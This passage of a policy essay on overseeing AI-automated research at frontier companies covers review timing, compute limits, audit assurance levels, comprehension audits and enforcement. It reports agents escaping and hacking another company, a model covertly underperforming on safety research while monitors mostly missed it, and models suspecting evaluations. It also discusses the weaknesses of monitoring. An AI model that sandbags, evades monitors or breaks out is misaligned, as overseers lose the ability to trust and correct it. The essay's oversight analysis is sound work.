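CAISI is probably much too small to review the research as well. The IFP recommends a staff of 184 and a budget of at least $84 million a year, while the America First Policy Institute, another think tank, suggests $50–100 million. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. CAISI's current budget and headcount are hard to determine from public sources, so the size of today's gap is uncertain.

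Even the recommended staff of 184 would be stretched. The IFP wants CAISI to place people inside the companies, and names seven leading American companies for CAISI to consult. If all of the staff worked only inside those seven, each company would get about 26 people. The IFP calls its figures a minimum and thinks managing a response to automated research would take substantially more.

It says CAISI's autonomy is more important than its size, and recommends giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. But it also suggests letting CAISI make contracts with the developers, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. This would weaken that autonomy, because CAISI would then be paying for some of the work it had to judge. NIH has been in that position since 2012.

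Even an independent government reviewer can be hard to trust if it works in secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting models before release and would share the details only with selected companies. The life-science board, by contrast, must publish its members' names and report annually on its recommendations.

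It may be best to divide the work. The company's own committee would do the first check, as a university's does. Embedded reviewers would then follow the research, and a government body would choose them, receive their reports and decide what happens next. This arrangement doesn't settle what each group would look at, or when.

### Ninety days is longer than a model generation

The federal life-science board should give its recommendation within 90 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. A 90-day review starting at its release would have ended in late February 2026, more than two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. A review starting at the release of Opus 4.6 would have ended in early May, about a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic believes, it grows by about two-thirds during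 one review.

Biologists can wait three months for a review because their experiment will be much the same when it ends. An AI review of that length would often end after the researchers had stopped using the model being reviewed. The review can be shorter if the reviewers are already inside the company and know how it works. What they review matters as much as how quickly they review it, and there are four main options for what to review.

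**Reviewing each project** is the closest match to reviewing a grant proposal, and the least practical option. If only one in ten of Anthropic's 30,000 agents started an experiment on a given day, and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, the reading would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers for one company. Ten minutes also isn't long enough to understand much about an experiment.

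Reviewers could approve types of work instead, much as NIH's draft speeds up review of listed types of low-risk biology. An AI company might get standing permission for its agents to speed up training code, as long as they stay within a limit on computing power and can't change their own monitoring. A person would review anything outside that permission. This would keep the number of reviews manageable, but reviewers would miss a danger that came from the combined effect of thousands of permitted experiments.

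One option is to review each large training run. Such runs are few and expensive, and a company can hardly start one by accident. It can also postpone one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment work. The company says no security incident prompted the delay.

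A reviewer at the start of a training run has only a plan to assess. She can ask whether people understand the training method and whether the security is adequate, but she can't yet test the model. Much of the model's ability may also come from later, smaller training runs that a size limit could miss.

The best single time to review automated research is probably before each internal deployment, when the model exists but hasn't started doing research. Reviewers can then test the model before its work affects the next one, whereas biologists can't test a virus that nobody has made yet.

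The law would have to define the moment carefully, though. A model can be in use before anyone considers it finished, as GPT-5.3-Codex was. The rule should apply to the first use of any version in capability research, except for tests of that version. Companies also update models often, and reviewers would need to decide which updates are large enough to count as a new model.

**Each capability checkpoint.** Bodkin and colleagues list Amodei's September proposal among those that would pace development by capability checkpoints. Under such proposals, a company could develop freely up to an agreed level of capability, then would have to meet a condition before going further. In Amodei's version, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He says this doesn't mean halting training. He expects that limiting the rate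 of progress would require companies to coordinate, and that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

Checkpoints have an advantage over reviews at fixed dates because they come more often when progress speeds up. If each doubling of task length triggered a review, reviews would come every four months at the current rate and every two months if that rate doubled. But checkpoints require a test that still works at the next level, and METR was already running short of tasks that were long enough in April.

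### Making the newest model wait

A different approach lets research continue but keeps the newest models out of it for a time. Lotz reports that Anthropic is adopting an experimental 14-day wait after it trains any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a small first step towards a speed limit.

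A 14-day wait would delay research only slightly. At Anthropic's rate of a doubling every four months, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 8% in that time. Older models can also continue the research, so less is lost than if all work stopped. The wait is more valuable for testing, since staff can look for flaws before the model has written any code for its successor. Two weeks may be enough for embedded reviewers to do the same, if the company gives them the model on the first day.

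AI Futures Project proposes a far longer wait. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, though nine months is a best guess. In early December 2026, this rule would have allowed Opus 4.6, released in February, but nothing that finished training after early March. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the newest model could handle tasks nearly five times as long as the best permitted model could.

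The forecasters like this rule because it postpones the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. They also think companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, which reverses the present order and gives everyone else time to react. And if the sceptics are right that AI contributes almost nothing to the pace of research, a nine-month wait should barely slow it.

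The nine-month rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to decide whether a model's activity counted as AI research, which brings back the problems of definition. The authors would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Additional training raises another problem. If every small update restarts the nine months, companies can't fix faults in their research models, but if updates don't restart them, a company could keep improving a nine-month-old model.

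### Limiting the computing power

The same forecasters propose a limit that doesn't depend on when a review takes place. A company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They estimate that useful discoveries from the safety work would be worth about another 5%. Anthropic's 6% for safety in July was a share of its research computing alone, so the share of all its computing would be smaller.

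Telling safety research from capability research is difficult, and AI Futures Project tries to avoid the need to. Companies would publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions, so a company that used it for capability research would pay the full cost of work that its rivals could also use. AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, low enough that it wouldn't matter much if all of it went to capabilities, and raising the share if the arrangement worked. It acknowledges that publishing everything could make the research less useful, because companies would avoid running safety experiments on code they wanted to keep secret.

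There are other ways around the limit. A developer could have an outside customer generate training data and then buy it back, so the proposal would forbid buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. People could also keep finding more efficient methods that need little computing.

The authors don't regard these limits as the best solution. A fixed share provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, and they would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety work. They would prefer to cap the level of risk, as judged by outside assessors, and give an illustrative limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. They call the limit "enormously high" and accept it only because they think full speed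 would be worse. Readers who think the danger is much lower will find the number strange. Assessors also may not be able to tell 1% from 3%, given how widely experts disagreed about H5N1 accidents.

### When the review is late

Each of these reviews needs a rule for what happens if the reviewer doesn't finish on time. Under the life-science policy, the project waits, because the agency decides only after the board makes its recommendation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a framework for frontier AI with the opposite rule. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

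For the first use of a model in research, waiting for review is the better default, at least for a short, fixed period. The company loses some speed but still has its older models, whereas a flaw that enters the next model may be very hard to remove. But a reviewer who can hold up a company by being slow has little reason to hurry, and the biologists whose projects stopped in 2025 have seen that a temporary suspension can last a long time. A regulator could allow only one extension, require the reviewer to justify it in writing, and have a senior official make the decision once it runs out.

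## Auditing automated research inside a company

A reviewer who clears a model for research can judge only the company's plans, so someone has to check later whether the company followed them. In biology, an auditor would read notes that people wrote about their own experiments, but at a frontier developer, AI agents run many of the experiments and write many of the notes.

### What an auditor has to establish

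The auditor has to find out what the AI did, who authorised it, how much computing power it used, and whether people could have caught a mistake.

Agents leave a fuller trail than people do. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning as they work, and that a company can monitor agents continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. But the volume of these records makes them hard to review. Anthropic's logs for August 2026 cover more than a billion actions. The history of a company's code is shorter and easier to search, but it often doesn't show which changes came from a model. Some coding tools don't label their work, and routine cleanup of a project's history can erase the labels that others add. Bodkin and colleagues tested one common clue, the name that a tool gives to its working copy of the code. They confirmed AI involvement in 98% of the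 changes that matched one tool's naming pattern, but in only 42% of those that matched another's.

To establish who authorised the work, an auditor can start with the list of things agents may do without approval, then read minutes, release checklists and records of staff concerns. These documents describe how the company is supposed to work, so the auditor also has to ask staff how decisions are really made. Even honest staff may struggle to answer when agents start other agents. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and put Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. To find out who approved a particular experiment, an auditor might then have to trace it back through several agents to a person who had approved something much vaguer. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever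 directed the work and accepted its results responsible for all of it, even if it involved hundreds of agent runs.

Computing power is easier to trace. Every large job needs chips, and the software that assigns them can record which account started the job, how many chips it used and for how long. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a strong safeguard against secret projects, because companies already track whatever uses a lot of computing. But job logs show how much computing a job used and little about what it was for. A thousand chips could be running a safety experiment or training the next product. Total computing use can also mislead, as OpenAI's hardly changed when the company restricted work on its Astra model.

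Auditors will find it hardest to establish whether people could have caught a mistake. Code reviews record that someone approved a change, and sometimes what they asked about it. Chan and colleagues suggest going back over known flaws to see who had reviewed the work and how long each flaw went unnoticed. They also suggest directing an AI system to sabotage an experiment, to see whether the company's safeguards detect it. However, the first method covers only flaws that someone eventually found. Bodkin and colleagues add that the sabotage test mainly examines automated safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the staff understand the work. An auditor can interview the staff, but researchers who haven't read their agents' code have an incentive to say they have.

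### How much an audit can prove

Anyone who relies on an audit needs to know how thorough it was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and has to trust the company less.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
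| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | A model, through an outside interface, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also computing records, samples of training logs, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs |
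| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and the chips themselves, with surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at AAL-1 might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor learns almost nothing about the company's research, because she has examined a model and hardly seen how the company uses it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat one part of an organisation as if it represented the whole. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares its written rules with what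 people do. That is enough to expose carelessness, but she still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is deceiving her. The audit would have to reach AAL-3 before she could state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They were much less certain about the higher levels, but thought these might be ready in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic roughly fits AAL-2 in length and method, but measuring the pace of research is a narrower task than auditing the company.

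*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier visits that were even smaller. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had missed. This is good evidence that outsiders are worth letting in. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had escaped and hacked another company, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

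Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work inside the companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The evaluators would first examine how the company monitors its agents, what the agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) are wary of such arrangements because they make it seem normal for a company to set the terms of its own evaluation. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. Charnock and colleagues would fix the terms in advance. The company could redact only sensitive material, and the evaluators would state whether a redaction mattered to their conclusions. These terms would help if the company agreed to them.

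Audit findings also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version and one use of a system. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, but at the pace of 2026, a developer could release and replace several models between audits.

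AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside testing of AI models. Evaluators use a checklist to show how each evaluation met those conditions. Readers of the results can learn from it, for example, that a developer withheld documents. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the access conditions cover AI systems, data and documentation, and not the development process, the underlying code or the people who did the work. An evaluation could meet AEF-1 in full without anyone asking whether the company's researchers understood their own experiments.

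### What a random audit would catch

The life-science rules include a simpler kind of audit. Under the U.S. government's July 2026 policy, the federal review board may each year randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, which are declarations that a project needs no special review. The policy sets no minimum, so the board could audit none. It also doesn't specify what auditors should do with the attestations they select.

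Suppose biologists sign 200 negative attestations, two of which are false, and the board audits 50. The chance that the sample leaves out the first false attestation is 150/200. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 149/199. The chance that it leaves out both is the product, about 0.56, so the board has about a 44% chance of picking at least one false attestation.

The auditors must also recognise a false attestation when the sample contains one. Suppose they do so only half the time. The sample has a 37.7% chance of containing exactly one false attestation, which they would catch half the time, and a 6.2% chance of containing both, in which case they would catch at least one 75% of the time. Overall, they have only about a 23% chance of catching a false attestation. If they recognised only one in ten, that chance would drop to about 5%.

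A larger sample can make up for poor recognition, but it takes a lot more work. Auditors who recognise half of the false attestations would have to examine 100 of the 200 to get back to 44%, and the policy doesn't allow that many.

Random audits work well only when a violation is easy to recognise, and in biology it often isn't. Lind attested that her tuberculosis study was potential DGOF research. If a colleague with a similar study attested that it wasn't, one auditor might call that false and another might call it a reasonable judgement, because the policy's key terms are vague. The colleague could also be sincerely wrong, and then the auditor would find no sign of bad faith.

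An AI company could avoid some of this difficulty by choosing carefully what people have to attest to. "People reviewed this work" is almost impossible to disprove, but an auditor can check "No agent started a training run above this size without approval from a named person" against the job logs. Most of what worries people about automated research is closer to the vague statement, though. In a comprehension audit, people explain their work aloud in an attempt to reveal any lack of understanding.

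### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors spend about two weeks learning the company's systems, much as a new engineer does. The auditors would then watch experiments, code changes and computing budgets for signs of inattention, such as a team whose output triples while its members comment less on each other's code. From this activity they would choose "contributions", pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. They would pick some because they look risky and others at random, so that the results also show how common the problem is.

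They study the contribution without telling the team. Then they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch. It lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They also have to say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. The depth of understanding they need varies by subject:

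| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited | The inner workings of the model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The bottom row keeps the test realistic, since nobody in the industry can fully explain why large models behave as they do. At least one member of the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but it doesn't have to be the same person each time.

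The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap means failure. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with two invented cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In one, a team has built software that tries many training configurations and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that runs that stop early aren't ranked. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software replaces their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one. Nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every change to the code and all the routine measures looked healthy.

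In the other case, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again, reports only the second result and can't justify ignoring the first. He still passes the audit, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he understood what he had done and, when the auditor pressed him, what was wrong with it. Bodkin and colleagues want a failed audit to mean only that people no longer understand the work, and they hope this gives staff less reason to hide ordinary errors. The drawback is that a contribution can pass with its science still wrong.

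If a contribution fails the audit, the company must immediately stop developing it and pause the release of anything that depends on it, including releases for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The company also puts a team's work on hold if the team doesn't hold the meeting in time. After a conditional pass, the team gets a deadline to improve.

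Team members can correct a draft of the report, and they or their managers can appeal. Appeals go to a review board, which might be a regulator, a body that accredits auditors, or an oversight team within the company. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second examination. The pause stays in force during the appeal. In Lind's laboratory, by contrast, the duty to halt begins only when she notices something herself.

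Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

These figures hold only if the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would need 45 audits rather than 22 for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Two auditors who together complete two audits a week would need more than five months to do 45.

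A three-month pilot with 22 audits would take only about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and set up their access. But nobody has run one yet. If a pilot found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the questions were too easy. Bodkin and colleagues also want the meetings to be blameless, with no effect on anyone's performance review. That may be hard to keep up when a poor answer has just delayed a release the whole company was waiting for.

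Some researchers reject the premise that people must understand automated research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a published agenda for fully automating AI research without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that relies on automated review. If AI systems eventually do research that is sound but too difficult for people to follow, requiring people to understand it would block good work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that even supporters of full automation admit that making it safe is an open problem, and that human understanding should stay mandatory until someone presents a strong case for safety without it. This seems right for now, but companies will find the rule harder to accept each year, because it limits the speed of research to how fast people can learn.

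### What happened to code review in open-source projects

No frontier developer publishes figures on how well its staff understand AI-written work. For indirect evidence, Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who proposed a code change and who commented on it. Across 2,135 projects from 224 organisations, they compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter included about 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes.

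| Measure | Early 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes with traces of AI | 0% | 17% |
| Code that the median regular contributor submits per quarter | 6,260 lines | 17,720 lines |
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed, no traces of AI | Nearly 80% | Nearly 80% |
| The same for accounts that submit changes in bulk | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no traces of AI | 4.0 | About 1.8 |
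| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, traces of AI | None to measure | About 1.4 |

People still review most changes, but they write far fewer comments per line. They may be putting in as much effort as before but not keeping up with the growing volume of code. By a rough calculation, if reviewers wrote the same number of comments while the code grew to 2.8 times its former volume, the rate per line would fall to about 35% of what it was. The actual figure for changes with traces of AI was 36%, though the two measures cover somewhat different groups of people, so the match may be partly luck.

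The evidence that AI caused this is weaker. Comments fell almost as much on changes with no traces of AI, to 46% of the earlier rate. Contributors with no detected use of AI also submitted 2.3 times as much code as before. Many of them may have used AI without leaving a trace, which Bodkin and colleagues think is common. Changes with traces of AI were about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

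The review rate fell most for the bulk accounts. These 42 accounts each had at least 300 accepted changes in some quarter, and their share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Bodkin and colleagues defined them by volume alone, so some may be running simple scripts that need little review. Among projects active throughout the study, their review rate fell less, to about 40%. A frontier developer may also be quite different from an open-source project. For example, its staff can discuss a change in person, which would leave no comment to count.

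### When AI writes the records and checks them

If one of a company's agents writes a false record, an honest company can unknowingly give it to an auditor. The four assurance levels mainly deal with how far the auditor has to trust the company, but with automated research the company also has to work out how far it can trust its own agents' accounts.

Staff have already started to depend on those accounts. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that "we have really no choice" but to have a second copy of the Astra model read what the first produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

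In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that this same model, GPT-6 Astra, had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The company's monitors mostly missed this, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly.

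Disappointing results are normal in research, so an auditor can't treat them alone as evidence of a problem. Staff had noticed some odd behaviour, but OpenAI could measure the gap only by comparing matched tasks. Auditors could make the same comparison by rerunning a sample of a company's work under different descriptions, which would give them evidence that doesn't depend on what an agent wrote about itself. They would need to repeat the test for every new model, because one model's result may not hold for the next. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, showed essentially no gap.

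Special tests may also become a poorer guide to everyday behaviour. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but an auditor can no longer assume that it would do the same in ordinary work. Records of ordinary work therefore matter more, but AI systems are also writing more of them.

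An auditor can rely more on records that the agent did not write. For example, the software that assigns chips records when a job began and how many chips it used, and the agent doing the job normally has no part in writing that entry. A summary of what an experiment found, or an explanation of why the agent changed its plan, is the agent's own account. An auditor can treat the summary as a lead and then look for the raw results. Tamper-evident logs, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-4, make later changes to records detectable. In the usual design, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain. An unbroken chain proves that nobody has altered the log, but it does not show that what the agent originally entered was true.

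Auditors will need AI themselves, because no team of people can read a billion actions. Charnock and colleagues report that during the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But Chan and colleagues think automated tools could eventually oversee research better or more cheaply than people can. A second model from another developer might help, since two copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

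People can also check an AI reviewer by re-examining a random sample of the actions it clears. If it clears a million actions and people find nothing wrong in a sample of 300, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared actions were bad. That could still leave nearly 10,000 bad actions. Anthropic blocks about one action in 47,000, and a sample of 300 would have less than a 1% chance of including anything that rare. Sampling by hand can therefore reveal widespread problems, such as a general loss of understanding, but it is nearly useless for finding rare, serious ones. For those, it makes more sense for people to examine every instance of a few important events, such as a change to the monitoring system or the start of a large training run.

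### What hardware could verify

Most of this evidence passes through software that the company controls. Hardware-based verification would take some of it from the chips instead. In hardware attestation, a chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which program it is running. An outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature without trusting the company that owns the chip. With a complete inventory of the chips in a data centre, auditors might be able to confirm how much computing each job used, whether any large training run was missing from the company's account, and whether the model in use was the one they had tested.

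IFP wants the government to speed up this work through an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), which CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium would build and deploy prototypes, provide test hardware for government, companies and nonprofits, run prize competitions with philanthropic money, and coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also proposes separate research programmes at two federal funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation.

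One reason for such audits is that if the United States and China ever agreed to limit automated research, neither would trust the other to comply. IFP suggests using the existing AI dialogue between the two governments to prepare ways of checking compliance. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4, which they describe as "treaty-grade", for the same use. At that level, inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering.

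Chips can't show what a calculation was for. Hardware could confirm how much computing a company used in total, but not how much of it went to capability research, which AI Futures Project wants to limit. It also couldn't enforce the group's nine-month wait by itself. A chip might prove that a new model was running on a certain day, but not whether the model was answering customers or designing its successor. Chips outside the inventory would provide no evidence. A signed record would look the same whether a researcher had studied the results for a week or never opened them, so hardware can't replace the interview.

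The timing is also tight. AIVEC is still a proposal, and even if AAL-4 is achieved in late 2027, as hoped, that would be only months before March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher.

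## Enforcing the rules on private companies

An audit achieves little unless someone can make the company act on its findings. In American life-science research, the agency funding the work can usually do this because it can stop paying. AI companies, however, get most of their money from sources other than such agencies.

### What a university stands to lose

By mid-January 2027, agencies are supposed to write the terms of the July 2026 policy into every life-science grant and contract. If Lind breaks those terms, the U.S. government can revoke her funding immediately and bar her from federal life-science money for up to five years. It can also treat her violation as her university's, which would put the university's other life-science grants at risk and give its administrators a strong reason to watch her.

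The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Recipients must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which is one of the things a plaintiff must prove under the Act. A defendant who loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If a court counted the whole of a university's $2 million grant as the loss, the university could owe more than $6 million. Private citizens can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a technician who knew an attestation was false would have a financial reason to report it.

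The Act applies only to people who know a statement is false or are reckless about its truth, so a sincere misjudgement of "substantial risk" isn't fraud. The Supreme Court also held in 2016 that a requirement does not become material just because the government labels it material. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's advice to clients, treats the clause's reach as an open question until agencies write the award terms.

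All these penalties depend on federal money. In its first footnote, the policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States requires "additional statutory action", and it leaves privately funded work to an interagency working group. Until Congress acts, a private laboratory that ignores the policy risks only its eligibility for future federal funding and contracts.

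### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, held the NIH grant that paid for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan. Neither the 2014 pause nor the P3CO framework stopped this work. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* reports that Ralph Baric, one of the project's lead researchers, said the virus had already adapted to human receptors, so experiments on its transmissibility did not count as gain-of-function research. But in 2016 NIH had separately required EcoHealth to stop and tell the agency if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus.

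NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one chimeric virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 report. Its next progress report, due in September 2019, arrived almost two years late, and it never produced the Wuhan laboratory notebooks that NIH had asked for. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025, more than five years after the late report was due.

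NIH caused part of the delay. The HHS inspector general later found that NIH had improperly terminated the grant in April 2020 and had been slow to follow up on the missing report. In 2023 NIH restarted the grant without the work in Wuhan.

HHS based its case against EcoHealth on late reports, missing records and poor supervision of a partner. It never had to prove that the experiments met its definition of dangerous research, which would have been much harder than checking a due date or a tenfold limit. Even so, the two sides disagreed about what EcoHealth had reported and when. The penalty was serious for EcoHealth, which relied heavily on federal grants.

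### A law that covers private laboratories

Under a law that Congress passed in 2002, a private company that keeps a select agent such as plague bacteria must register just as a university must, whoever pays for the research. Anyone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, and an institution can face civil fines of up to $500,000, before adjustment for inflation. The July 2026 policy leaves these rules in place.

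Enforcement can also be quicker, as it was at Texas A&M, where it took about ten months. Officials learned in April 2007 that the university had not reported its worker's brucellosis. By the end of June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had suspended all the university's work with listed agents, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and American inspectors could visit Texas but not Wuhan. The Texas violation was also easy to prove, because the bacterium was on the list and the university hadn't reported the infection.

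The nearest equivalent in AI research to a listed bacterium is the computing power used to train a model, which several AI laws use to decide whom they cover. Regulators can use it to identify the company, but not to find out what the company does with the model afterwards.

### Why grant conditions barely affect AI companies

Frontier developers rely on investors and customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, puts developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years in its top category. Losing such a contract would cost even the smallest of these developers at most 4% of that revenue. By contrast, a university that lost all its federal life-science grants might have to close laboratories.

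Governments therefore need other ways to make AI companies comply:

| Measure | Does it reach internal deployment? | Does it reach automated R&D? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only through catastrophic risk | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Only through catastrophic risk | Signed; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly | Partly, as a possible risk | In force; fines possible since August |
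| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Only through catastrophic risk | Not enacted |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | Yes, by name | Not enacted |
| Licensing before release | Usually not | No | Proposed |
| Licensing of training | Possibly | Possibly | Proposed |
| Government purchasing | If the contract requires it | If the contract requires it | Available now |
| Liability | After someone suffers harm | After someone suffers harm | Ordinary law applies |
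| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for serious dangers | Possibly | In force in California; federal bill not enacted |

A new Congress convenes in January 2027, and any federal bill that hasn't passed by then will expire. Its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover developers' internal use of their own models. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents. SB 53 also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Neither law requires developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

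IFP observes that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the mid-2026 incident in which its agents reached the internet and hacked other companies. SB 53's definitions help explain why. Loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the hacking injured anyone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in a way that shows catastrophic risk is materially higher, but the developer is the first to judge whether that has happened.

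Another weakness is that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks. In Hyperdimensional, Ball compares this to requiring Walmart to publish accounts that no auditor checks. Within a day of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, an activist group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. Ball takes no position on the allegation, but he complains that people had to argue about it online because no trusted institution could settle what OpenAI's policy meant. Early drafts of both laws required audits, but legislators removed the requirement.

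Ball also doubts that officials could write good safety standards. He prefers private verifiers under federal supervision, though he discloses a small stake in an AI insurance startup that might benefit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while more modest ones based on what companies already do have become law. Such laws can stop a company from quietly abandoning its promises, but they add few new requirements.

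States may be moving beyond this, as the coming audit requirement in Illinois suggests. In September, California's governor ordered faster implementation of a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

### The European Union

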